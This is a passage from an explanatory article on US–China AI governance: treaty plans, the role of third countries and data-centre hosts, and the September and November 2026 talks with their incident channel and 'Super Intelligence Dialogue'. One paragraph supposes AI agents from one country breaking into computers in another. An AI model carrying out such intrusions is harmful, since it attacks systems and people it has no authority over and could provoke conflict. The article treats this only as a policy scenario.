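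The expected advantage for China also depends on the American lead, so a deal would become harder to reach if China caught up. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, which he expects would slow Chinese ones too, and then invite China to do the same. The United States could then act without waiting for Beijing, but only for a while. In Gan's example, a leader can stop alone for at most 12 months before the follower passes it.

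Other countries would have less say than the United States and China in either plan. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join if the two powers offer security and access to AI, with sanctions for those that refuse. In Plan A, they would be close to non-voting observers. Astral Codex Ten defends this by saying that no other country could do much with AI anyway, but that is hard to reconcile with the role of Taiwanese and Dutch companies in making chips.

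Countries that host data centres under Plan A have reason to be cautious. Canada would be paid to host Chinese data centres, but if the treaty failed, the military operation would take place on its territory. Davidson adds that the threat of destruction gets more complicated once a third power could also race. If Europe caught up, it might place some data centres within America's reach and others within China's. The United States could then stop a European breakout only with China's help.

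### The talks of September and November 2026

The talks between the two governments have been far more modest than either plan. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November. The United States said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Reuters reported that China said only that it valued the American use of it. China's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

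If AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other, officials could use an incident channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. They could also use it to raise accusations of cheating if the two countries ever agreed to limits. But a promise to talk does not require either country to train smaller models, declare its chips or admit inspectors, so a government could keep every commitment made in September and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

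The dialogue that Trump, Xi and President Putin promised in Shenzhen in November was about nuclear risks. To keep China away from American chips, Washington demanded information that month from overseas data centres with Chinese customers. An inspector verifying a pause would want much the same information.
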